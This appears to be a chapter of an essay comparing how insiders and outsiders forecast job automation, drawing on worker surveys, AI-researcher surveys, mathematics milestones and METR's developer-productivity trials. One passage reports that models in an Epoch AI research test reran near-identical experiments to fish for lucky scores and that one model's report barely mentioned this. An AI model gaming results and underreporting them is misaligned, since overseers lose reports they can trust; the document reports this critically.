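Even a proven gap could have more than one explanation. If people's estimates for their own jobs (*p*) are too low, they are flattering themselves. If their estimates for other jobs (*q*) are too high, they are underestimating the difficulty of work they have never done, as the domain-blindness claim predicts. The five years in the Quartz poll ended in 2022, and far fewer than half of all jobs had disappeared, so readers' predictions about their own jobs have proved much more accurate than their predictions about everyone else's. This is weak evidence that they understood their own jobs, because anyone who expected little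 automation of any job would also have been accurate over those years.

### Workers and AI experts rating the same tasks

Comparing the two groups on the same tasks avoids some of these problems. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built the WORKBank database at Stanford University from ratings they collected between January and May 2025. It covers 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. The raters were 1,500 workers, who judged only tasks they had done themselves, and 52 AI experts, most of whom were Outsiders to most of the occupations. Both groups rated each task on a five-point scale of human involvement. At level 1 an AI system does the task alone, at level 3 the person and the system are equal partners, and at level 5 the system cannot function without continuous human involvement.

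Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5 per cent and a lower one for about a quarter.

Part of the disagreement is probably noise. Two groups picking at random among five levels would match on 20 per cent of tasks. The experts did not agree especially well with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51 for their ratings, even after extra reviews meant to make them more consistent.

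The wording of the question also makes the workers' answers hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues describe them as the involvement workers *want*, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". That is close to asking what is feasible, and some workers may have answered on that basis while others said what they would like. The experts had no job of their own at stake in most of their answers.

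WORKBank contains some direct evidence about self-protection. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each task and how worried they would be about their job if it could. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.22, so worry accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in what workers wanted. Enjoyment of the task mattered slightly more, at −0.28. People with more than ten years in the job wanted automation somewhat more than those with one or two years, which would be unexpected if pride in a skill grew with experience. In recorded interviews, 28 per cent of workers voiced some fear or doubt about AI. Among them, 45 per cent distrusted its accuracy or ability and 23 per cent feared replacement. Shao and colleagues caution that workers worried about their jobs or about surveillance may not have answered honestly, and such workers would probably also hide their fear.

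Experts can misjudge AI too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that they can be too optimistic about it, much as workers can misjudge it out of fear or unfamiliarity. In WORKBank, the experts may sometimes have been too cautious. Mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only two of the 104 occupations they put mainly at level 5, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The rating may have been fair for the systems of early 2025, but it was soon out of date.

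### Employers' forecasts of layoffs

Employers may not have done the jobs they oversee, but they decide whether to dismiss people, and their forecasts of dismissals are easier to check than forecasts of automatability. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in and around New York about AI. In its *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), most firms that expected to use AI planned to retrain staff, and far fewer planned to change their headcount. In August 2025, 1 per cent of service firms using AI reported layoffs because of it in the previous six months, down from 10 per cent a year earlier (New York Fed, 2025), but 13 per cent expected such layoffs in the months ahead (Fortune, 2025).

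The New York Fed's September 2026 follow-up, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, found that more than 60 per cent of service firms were using AI, up from 40 per cent in 2025, but that layoffs remained uncommon and retraining was still the main response. The firms surveyed in 2025 therefore seem to have expected too many layoffs, though the size of their error is uncertain because the later survey may have missed some dismissals in the months they were forecasting. The tax advisers seem to have erred in the opposite direction, but on a different question. The same person could underrate what software can do and overestimate how soon it will lead to layoffs.

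Executives and employees disagree about how AI will affect employment over the next three years. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper circulated by the University of Chicago, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. AI News gives the comparison for the United States alone, where executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent. Both forecasts might be influenced by what each group hopes for, whether keeping their jobs or saving on wages. Employment records could show in three years which group was closer, but a difference of less than two percentage points will be hard to attribute to AI.

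### Separating knowledge from self-protection

Insiders who give low estimates might know more about the job than the experts do, or they might be defending it. Neither German study was designed to tell these explanations apart, though it can be done.

Researchers could test insiders' judgment by asking them about past automation. An adviser could estimate how much of a clerk's work software took over between 2015 and 2025, and the researchers could compare the answer with time sheets and old job descriptions. Someone who knows the work well should get this roughly right, while someone who plays down automation out of pride would probably give too low a figure. Brüll and colleagues checked some of their respondents' statements against records. Advisers' reports of their firms' size and revenue agreed well with company accounts, and most gave the year of their appointment accurately. This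 shows they were careful with facts that didn't threaten them, but nobody checked their memory of automation.

Paying for accuracy would discourage people from saying less than they believe. Suppose a forecaster reports a chance *r* that software will do a certain task in most tax offices within two years, and the researcher pays

100 × (1 − (*r* − *x*)²) euros

where *x* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who really believes the chance is *p* loses, on average, 100 × (*r* − *p*)² euros by reporting anything else. An adviser who privately thinks 30 per cent but says 10 per cent would lose 4 euros, so the stakes would have to be fairly high to outweigh much pride. Payment also cannot correct a belief that is sincere and wrong. Lergetporer and colleagues came near to measuring commitment in money when they asked what share of their wages people would give up during training.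 The average was 9.6 per cent, and 1.3 points more among people who had seen their occupation's score, but no one had to give up anything. The New York taxi drivers who bought medallions did risk real money on their own trade, and it did not save them from being too optimistic.

The third possibility is to ask retired Insiders, who know the work but no longer depend on it. Tax advisers keep their title for life, so many retired ones remain on the German register. Some of them answered the survey by Brüll and colleagues, but their answers were removed because the study was about active firms. If those answers still exist, researchers could compare them with the answers of practising advisers of a similar age. If the retired advisers' estimates were much closer to the official scores, that would suggest practising advisers were being defensive. Similar estimates from both groups would be evidence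 against self-protection, though retired advisers may still take pride in their profession. People who retired within the past two or three years would be the most useful to ask, since those who left earlier may never have worked with the software they were asked to judge.

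## AI researchers and mathematicians forecasting their own fields

A German tax adviser who doubts that software can do a clerk's work may not know what software can do. AI researchers build the technology that might automate their own jobs, so their forecasts should be good if knowing the job and knowing AI are enough. Mathematicians know only the job, but AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics that some forecasts about it can already be checked.

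### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers three times with nearly the same questions. In spring 2016 it wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people answered (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). In summer 2022 it got 738 responses from authors at the same two conferences. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal, offered $50 per person, and got 2,778 responses, 15 per cent of those it reached.

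Respondents estimated when unaided machines could do an occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with jurors. They therefore did not have to predict the effects of law and public trust, which caused errors in the forecasts about radiologists, though "more cheaply" meant they still had to consider cost to some extent.

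Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they turned the 2023 answers into dates. They gave a random half of the respondents a set of probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked in how many years the chance would reach each one. They gave the other half a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and asked how likely the event was by then. Either way, three answers mark three points on a curve that rises over time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve *F* to each person's points and averaged the curves of all *n* people:

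*P*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The forecast date is the year in which *P* reaches one half.

The survey asked for forecasts in two logically equivalent ways. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected machines to beat humans at every task in 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it in 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives better forecasts, so they weight both equally.

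All three surveys asked about the same four occupations. In the table, the 2023 dates are approximate because they come from the order of points on a published chart. The last column covers only the respondents who received probabilities.

| Occupation | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | Almost none |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2032–2035 | 3 to 4 years earlier |
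| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 6 years earlier |
| AI researcher | 2096–2140 | After the surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years earlier |

In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for the automation of AI researchers' work was 2096 among respondents who took their first degree in Europe and 2140 among those who took it in North America. The journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the surveys and finds that the forecast dates for truck drivers, shop staff and surgeons were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Only the date for AI researchers moved closer. Judged by the later surveys, the 2016 respondents had expected automation too early in three occupations they had never worked in and too late in their own.

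These surveys are closer than the earlier cases to the test proposed at the start, because the same people answered one question about several jobs, including their own. But the respondents all have the same job, with no truckers or surgeons among them, so we can't tell whether AI research is harder for everyone to forecast than truck driving.

None of the four outcomes has arrived, but the revisions already show a minimum size for the errors. If a group gives two dates 22 years apart for the same event, at least one must be wrong by 11 years or more, whenever the event happens. The same reasoning gives a minimum error of about 3 years for surgeons, less than 2 for shop staff, and almost zero for truckers. On this measure, the respondents were least reliable about AI research, the job they knew best. The measure is rough, since a distant date has more room to move than a near one, and the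 95 per cent confidence interval for the 22-year gap runs from about 9 to 35 years. In the 2023 survey, people skipped the question about how many years it would take until machines could do an AI researcher's work more often than any other.

### The last job to go

The 774 people who received that set of questions in 2023 first named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, then forecast the automation of all occupations. Grace and colleagues sorted the named occupations into O\*NET's job families. "Computer and Mathematical" had the most answers with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39.

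The most popular answer was the occupational family that includes AI researchers, programmers and mathematicians. This is weaker evidence than it seems of the pride that may have influenced the tax advisers. Fewer than one in eight of the 774 respondents chose that family, and all 774 had just answered a question about AI researchers, which would have put the occupation in their minds. Some may also have placed AI research near the end without any pride, reasoning that somebody has to build the machines that take over everything else.

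The date for all occupations was much stranger. In 2023 the respondents gave an even chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116, about 70 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too, so the second date should not be later than the first.

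Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. They suggest that some people may have predicted when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions, or thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Thinking through four particular jobs first may also have made people more cautious. Thinking about tasks made automation look closer here, but more distant when economists reworked the Oxford forecast, so we cannot assume that asking about tasks corrects a forecast in a known direction.

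The respondents also supplied the material for a third forecast, probably without noticing. They said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then extended the line:

projection = years in the area / share of the distance covered

The formula assumes constant progress, so someone who had seen a quarter of the distance to human-level performance covered in five years gets a projection of 20 years. The median projection was 19 years. If anything, that should be too long, because 60 per cent of respondents had seen progress in their area speed up. So AI researchers who reported on their own area implied human-level performance in about two decades, while those who forecast the job of AI researcher put it several decades later. The job takes more than one area of AI, but the gap is too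 large for that to be the whole explanation.

In surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2023, neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to when respondents expected machines to match humans at everything. Where they had studied made a large difference. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

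In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 2060 from a similar survey in late 2019, and AI Impacts got 2060 again in summer 2022. Within the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT came out, the date moved up to 2047. The researchers had known about large language models for years, and many had worked on them, but they revised their forecasts at the same time as everybody else.

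### AI research as a job in late 2026

In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) about which parts of their work machines would take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected better coding assistants and then agents that could program by themselves in the near future.

The forecasters had the order right. By May 2026 Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) judged that AI had automated a major component of AI research, and machines now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. The newsletter relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. For the best system, this was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes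 in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in roughly four years, or a doubling every four or five months. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the progress is also getting harder to measure.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) described a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that it has never seen. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips used in AI research. The models had no internet access.

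Fable 5 produced no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol got 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after equal training times and left out what fell outside the rules, 15 per cent remained, and most of that came from earlier techniques. Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and someone who knew the field had to check everything.

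The SDPO paper was already in the training data of newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them, which partly corrects the researchers of 2024, who had mostly worried about ideas. Astra's coding was presumably excellent, but it could not get a known method to work as well as its inventors had.

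*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar verdict from two case studies. In each, agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both pieces of research. Epoch AI has also tried the latest models on its staff's everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

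The job is not fully automated, so nobody can say yet whether the 2023 respondents were wrong to put its automation after 2053. Some of their shorter forecasts will be easier to score. They gave even odds that a machine could replicate a published machine-learning study unaided by 2035, and that it could carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference by 2042. The 2042 date looks late if systems keep improving at close to the recent rate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. He knows more about unreleased systems than the survey respondents did, but like the heads of the driverless-car companies, he also has investors to persuade.

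Insiders have trouble even listing the tasks involved in AI research. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a first attempt at an O\*NET for the field, with more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch's staff do much of this work themselves, but they built the list from published studies and brainstorming and asked readers to point out missing tasks.

### Forecasts about mathematics

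The 2023 respondents expected AI to take longer to master mathematics than nearly all the other work they rated. They gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but put proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2045 and solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 2050. The ChatGPT effect does not appear in the forecast for publishable theorems, which was almost exactly the same as in 2022 among respondents who received probabilities.

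On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

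Read strictly, the survey question required more than Alpöge and Claude did, because the machine had to solve the problem "without more input from humans". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The question about theorems requires the machine to choose the theorems as well as prove them, and to do so routinely. Even so, hardly anyone who answered 2050 can have imagined that a person and a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis together in 2026.

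Other forecasters made predictions about easier mathematics, which could be checked sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in which nearly ninety superforecasters and a group of subject experts predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. In 2025 the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly, made forecasts about the Millennium problems.

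| Forecasters | Asked in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Olympiad gold around 2035, with a 2.3% chance by 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| Subject experts | 2022 | Olympiad gold around 2030, with an 8.6% chance by 2025 | The same |
| AI researchers | 2023 | A problem of Millennium rank, without human input, by 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026, with human guidance |
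| Expert panel | 2025 | A 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

The forecasts in every row of the table underestimated automation. The Olympiad forecasts would have scored badly under the payment rule suggested for the tax advisers. A superforecaster who gave a 2.3 per cent chance would have earned less than 5 euros out of a possible 100, and an expert who gave 8.6 per cent would have earned about 16.

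A surprising event does not prove that a forecast was bad, because unlikely things do happen. A rough way to see how surprised the others should have been is to suppose that the chance of success is the same every year. If a forecaster gives a probability *p* of the event within *T* years, then

chance within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

For the AI researchers, with *p* = 0.5, *T* = 27 and three years gone, this gives 7 per cent. For the expert panel, with *p* = 0.6, *T* = 15 and about one year gone, it gives 6 per cent. The real forecasts probably implied lower figures, since most people expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves. One such miss could be bad luck, but the Olympiad and Millennium forecasts missed in the same direction.

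Professional forecasters had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics earlier. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid a group of them to predict scores on MATH, a collection of problems from school competitions. They expected the best system to solve about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but a Google model solved 50 per cent.

Mathematicians' own forecasts are scarcer. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models solved under 2 per cent. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". The following month OpenAI announced a score of about 25 per cent for its o3 model, and by the end of 2025 the best score was around 40 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to Tao,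 because he had looked at some of the hardest problems and the models solved the easier ones first. Epoch AI now runs a version of the benchmark with problems that no mathematician had solved.

### The work or the pace

These forecasts may be the strongest evidence against the claim that people mispredict the automation of a job because they don't understand it. AI researchers forecasting the automation of their own work understood both AI and the job, and Tao knows mathematics about as well as anyone alive. Yet they all expected machines to progress slowly in their own fields. The AI researchers' forecasts about truck driving, a job few of them can have done, look better. Their date of 2027 was probably too early for most roads, but that error is smaller than the one on Millennium problems.

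A defender of the claim could reply that AI researchers are not mathematicians. They use mathematics every day, but most have never tried to publish a theorem in a top mathematics journal, so they may have overestimated how hard the work is, which is also a failure to understand the occupation. This reply would be convincing if mathematicians had forecast better, but we cannot tell whether they did from one remark by Tao about one set of problems, and AI Impacts never asked mathematicians its questions.

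A better defence is that these people knew the work but misjudged how fast AI would progress, which someone can do however well they know a job. The 2024 interviews support this, since the researchers correctly said which of their own tasks would be automated first. In his forecast about truckers, Viscelli likewise knew which drivers were at risk but had to take the timing from engineers.

But misjudging the pace of progress should have made every forecast err in the same direction, and it did not. In 2016, AI researchers expected driverless trucks too soon. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, five years before they could prove publishable theorems, and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within ten years. Moravec had warned in 1988 that machines would probably master such tasks in the opposite order. The researchers apparently judged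 difficulty by what is hard for people, although their profession was the most likely to have heard that this is a mistake.

Most of the 2023 respondents had noticed that their own area was speeding up, and their own forecasts implied human-level performance within about 20 years. They knew about the pace but did not use that knowledge when a question mentioned an occupation, so "ignorance of the pace" does not quite describe their error. The Olympiad forecasts suggest that knowledge of AI does help a little, because the experts gave nearly four times the superforecasters' probability, though at 8.6 per cent they still thought the outcome unlikely.

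Forecasting was difficult partly because it required knowing which kinds of thinking AI would learn fastest. Narayanan distinguishes work with instant feedback from work without it. This fits the split between the Riemann proof and the failed attempts to match SDPO, since testing a new training method costs thousands of dollars and requires a person who can spot a lucky result. Seeing this in advance required some knowledge of how mathematicians check their work and how AI systems learn. The AI researchers knew enough about both to see it, but as a group they still put theorems near the end of their list.

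Knowledge of the job may matter more for forecasting what happens next. Alpöge published only the code for his proof, without an ordinary paper. When the news broke, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still have to confirm that the statement the computer had checked was really the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true and what else the argument could prove, and 17 million lines of code are not a readable explanation of either. Someone who thinks mathematicians are paid to find proofs could conclude that the job is nearly over, much as Hinton did about reading scans. The surveys had no question about mathematicians as an occupation, so they contain no forecast of this to score.

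## Programmers, economists and AI experts forecasting the same trial

Nobody will be able to score most of the AI researchers' forecasts for years. But in 2025 METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, ran a trial on programmers that gave an answer within months. Economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers who took part all forecast the result before anyone knew it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial and the forecasts.

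### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 participants were experienced developers who worked regularly on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, most of which took a couple of hours or less. They estimated how long each task would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

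When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. METR paid $150 an hour instead of a bonus for each finished task, because developers might otherwise have split up the work or lowered their standards.

Some tasks are longer than others, so Becker and colleagues allowed for each task's difficulty by using the developer's own estimate:

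log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(time the developer expected without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the proportional change in time is *e*^*b* − 1. *b* was about 0.17, so tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). A simple ratio of average times gives 34 per cent, but by chance the tasks in the AI group were slightly longer. Developers timed themselves, and the slowdown was almost the same when Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead.

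### How far off the forecasts were

| Forecasters | Number | Forecast change in time | Error, with an actual change of +19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 16 | −24% | 43 points |
| Economists | 34 | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 54 | −38% | 57 points |
| Developers, looking back afterwards | 16 | −20% | 39 points |

All the signed errors are positive because every group expected AI to help more than it did. The developers' forecast was closer than the economists' by 15 points and the machine-learning experts' by 14. But a forecast of no effect would have missed by only 19 points, less than half the developers' error.

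Lack of domain knowledge would explain about a quarter of the economists' error if it accounted for the whole 15-point gap between their forecast and the developers'. That share would be 37 per cent if the true slowdown was 2 per cent, and 19 per cent if it was 39 per cent, the two ends of the confidence interval. In either case, the developers shared most of the economists' error.

Knowing about AI did not help either. The machine-learning experts, who came from leading AI companies and universities, gave an average forecast within a point of the economists'. Most people in machine learning write programs, so these experts were not complete Outsiders, but few had probably spent years maintaining a project like those in the trial. General programming experience does not seem to have been enough to forecast the result accurately.

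Forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of the machine-learning experts forecast a time saving of about 20 per cent or less, which was closer to the result than the developers' average forecast, but none forecast a slowdown. At least one economist did, but expected tasks to take 82 per cent longer, which was 63 percentage points too high and a larger error than the average economist's.

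### How fair the comparison was

The trial comes close to the ideal test proposed at the start, because all the forecasters were predicting the same measured quantity. METR gave the experts a briefing that explained the AI tools and how it had recruited the developers, and that listed every project's size, age and number of contributors. The briefing understated the share of developers who had used Cursor before, giving it as 25 per cent instead of 44 per cent, which should have made the experts more cautious, if anything.

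METR offered the experts money for accuracy, under a rule much like the one suggested for the tax advisers. They forecast the ratio *S*, the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, and most could earn up to

$50 × (1 − (*S* − guess)²)

or nothing if the result was negative. The measured *S* was 0.84. An expert who forecast a 39 per cent saving was guessing 1.64 and would have earned about $18. A guess equal to the developers' average forecast would have earned about $39. Any forecast of a saving above 46 per cent earned nothing, and at least a quarter of each expert group went that high. (Because payments stopped at zero, reporting an honest belief was not always the best strategy, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge.) The developers got no reward for accurate forecasts, so they did better with less reason to try.

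But the groups answered different questions. The developers estimated minutes for one task at a time, averaging about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it. The experts gave a single ratio for the whole trial. Someone who pictures a particular bug may predict a smaller speedup than someone who thinks about AI and programming in general. The AI researchers' forecasts moved by 17 years depending on whether the question asked for a date or a probability, so wording could easily account for a 15-point difference.

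The trial also covered only one occupation. Developers may have come closer because they knew the work, or because they were more careful forecasters. To tell which, METR would have had to run a similar trial on economists and ask the developers to forecast that too. Sixteen people is a small sample, although AI slowed down three-quarters of them. And the trial measured how much time a person saves by using a machine, not how much of the job a machine could do alone.

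### What the developers knew

The developers understood their own tasks well in some respects. Their time estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They could also tell which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. But they were too optimistic about all of the tasks.

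Much of what went wrong involved tacit knowledge. Developers told METR that the AI lacked their undocumented knowledge of the project. One compared it to a new contributor, and another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, but the model had no access to that information. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and tidying its output and another 4 per cent waiting for it. AI also seemed to slow them down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

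Outsiders could hardly have known about the odd line of code. The developers did know about such things, but they did not use that knowledge when they forecast that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time. Even after finishing, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the study.

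The developers' optimism may also have contributed to the slowdown. They were free to leave the AI off, so if they could tell when it would waste time, access to it should not have slowed them down overall. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five likely causes. The time the tasks took may therefore have depended on the developers' opinion of Cursor as well as on what the software could do.

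Professional pride would have pushed the developers' forecasts in the other direction. But they probably had little reason to feel defensive, because they controlled the tool, Cursor, and METR was not asking whether it could replace them.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task on their own. In February 2026 METR published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) and explained why it did not trust them.

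| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so alone they do not prove that AI saved any time. But METR (2026) thinks it probably saved more than these estimates suggest. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR was now offering only $50 an hour. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 per cent held back some tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

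Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four. The average saving is 30 per cent, but if the developer keeps the four tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, it will find a saving of 10 per cent.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

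### From wrong to right in a year

The developers' original forecast of a 24 per cent saving was 43 points out in early 2025. The same forecast for the second trial would have been 6 points out for the returning developers. The experts' forecasts of 38 and 39 per cent would have been about 20 points out, and if the trial understated the saving by as much as METR suspects, they may have been nearly right. Both groups' errors would have shrunk without either group learning more about programming.

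Among the returning developers, the estimate moved by 37 points between the two trials, well over twice the gap between the Insiders' and Outsiders' forecasts. The confidence intervals overlap and only ten of the sixteen developers came back, so some of the movement may be chance, but the date a forecast referred to seems to have mattered more than who made it. The trial's result went out of date just as quickly. By mid-2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, and a manager still relying on the mid-2025 finding that AI slows down experienced programmers would probably have been making a worse mistake than the economists.

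Later measurements all point to larger gains, but none repeats the original comparison. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers were a 1.3-fold gain in March 2025 and a twofold gain in March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. Producing the same value 1.3 times as fast would cut the time by 23 per cent, almost exactly what the developers in the first trial had forecast. A year later, then, respondents recalled a gain of about that size from a month when those developers were doing much of the work on which AI slowed them down. However, the survey asked about value rather than speed, and many of the respondents were academics rather than maintainers of large projects.

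METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, but they may instead have overcorrected.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a way around developers' reluctance to work without AI. Every participant got a model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the study compares two models, it cannot be used to score forecasts that compare working with AI to working without it.

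Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code its staff merged each day. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

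Even an accurate forecast of time saved would not be enough to predict what will happen to programmers' jobs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain showed up in the firms' software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revising. METR's trials counted the developer's time but not the reviewer's, so a developer could save an hour in such a trial while adding half an hour to a colleague's work.

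### Recruiters and an AI interviewer

In a trial in another occupation, insiders made the opposite error. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that had 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Applicants were randomly assigned to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent, or choose between them. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

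The AI interviews led to better results than professional recruiters had forecast. Job offers rose by 12 per cent, the number of people starting work by 18 per cent, and the number still there after 30 days by 17 per cent, according to *Voice AI in Firms*. The last figure matters most because it suggests recruiters were not simply making more offers to unsuitable people.

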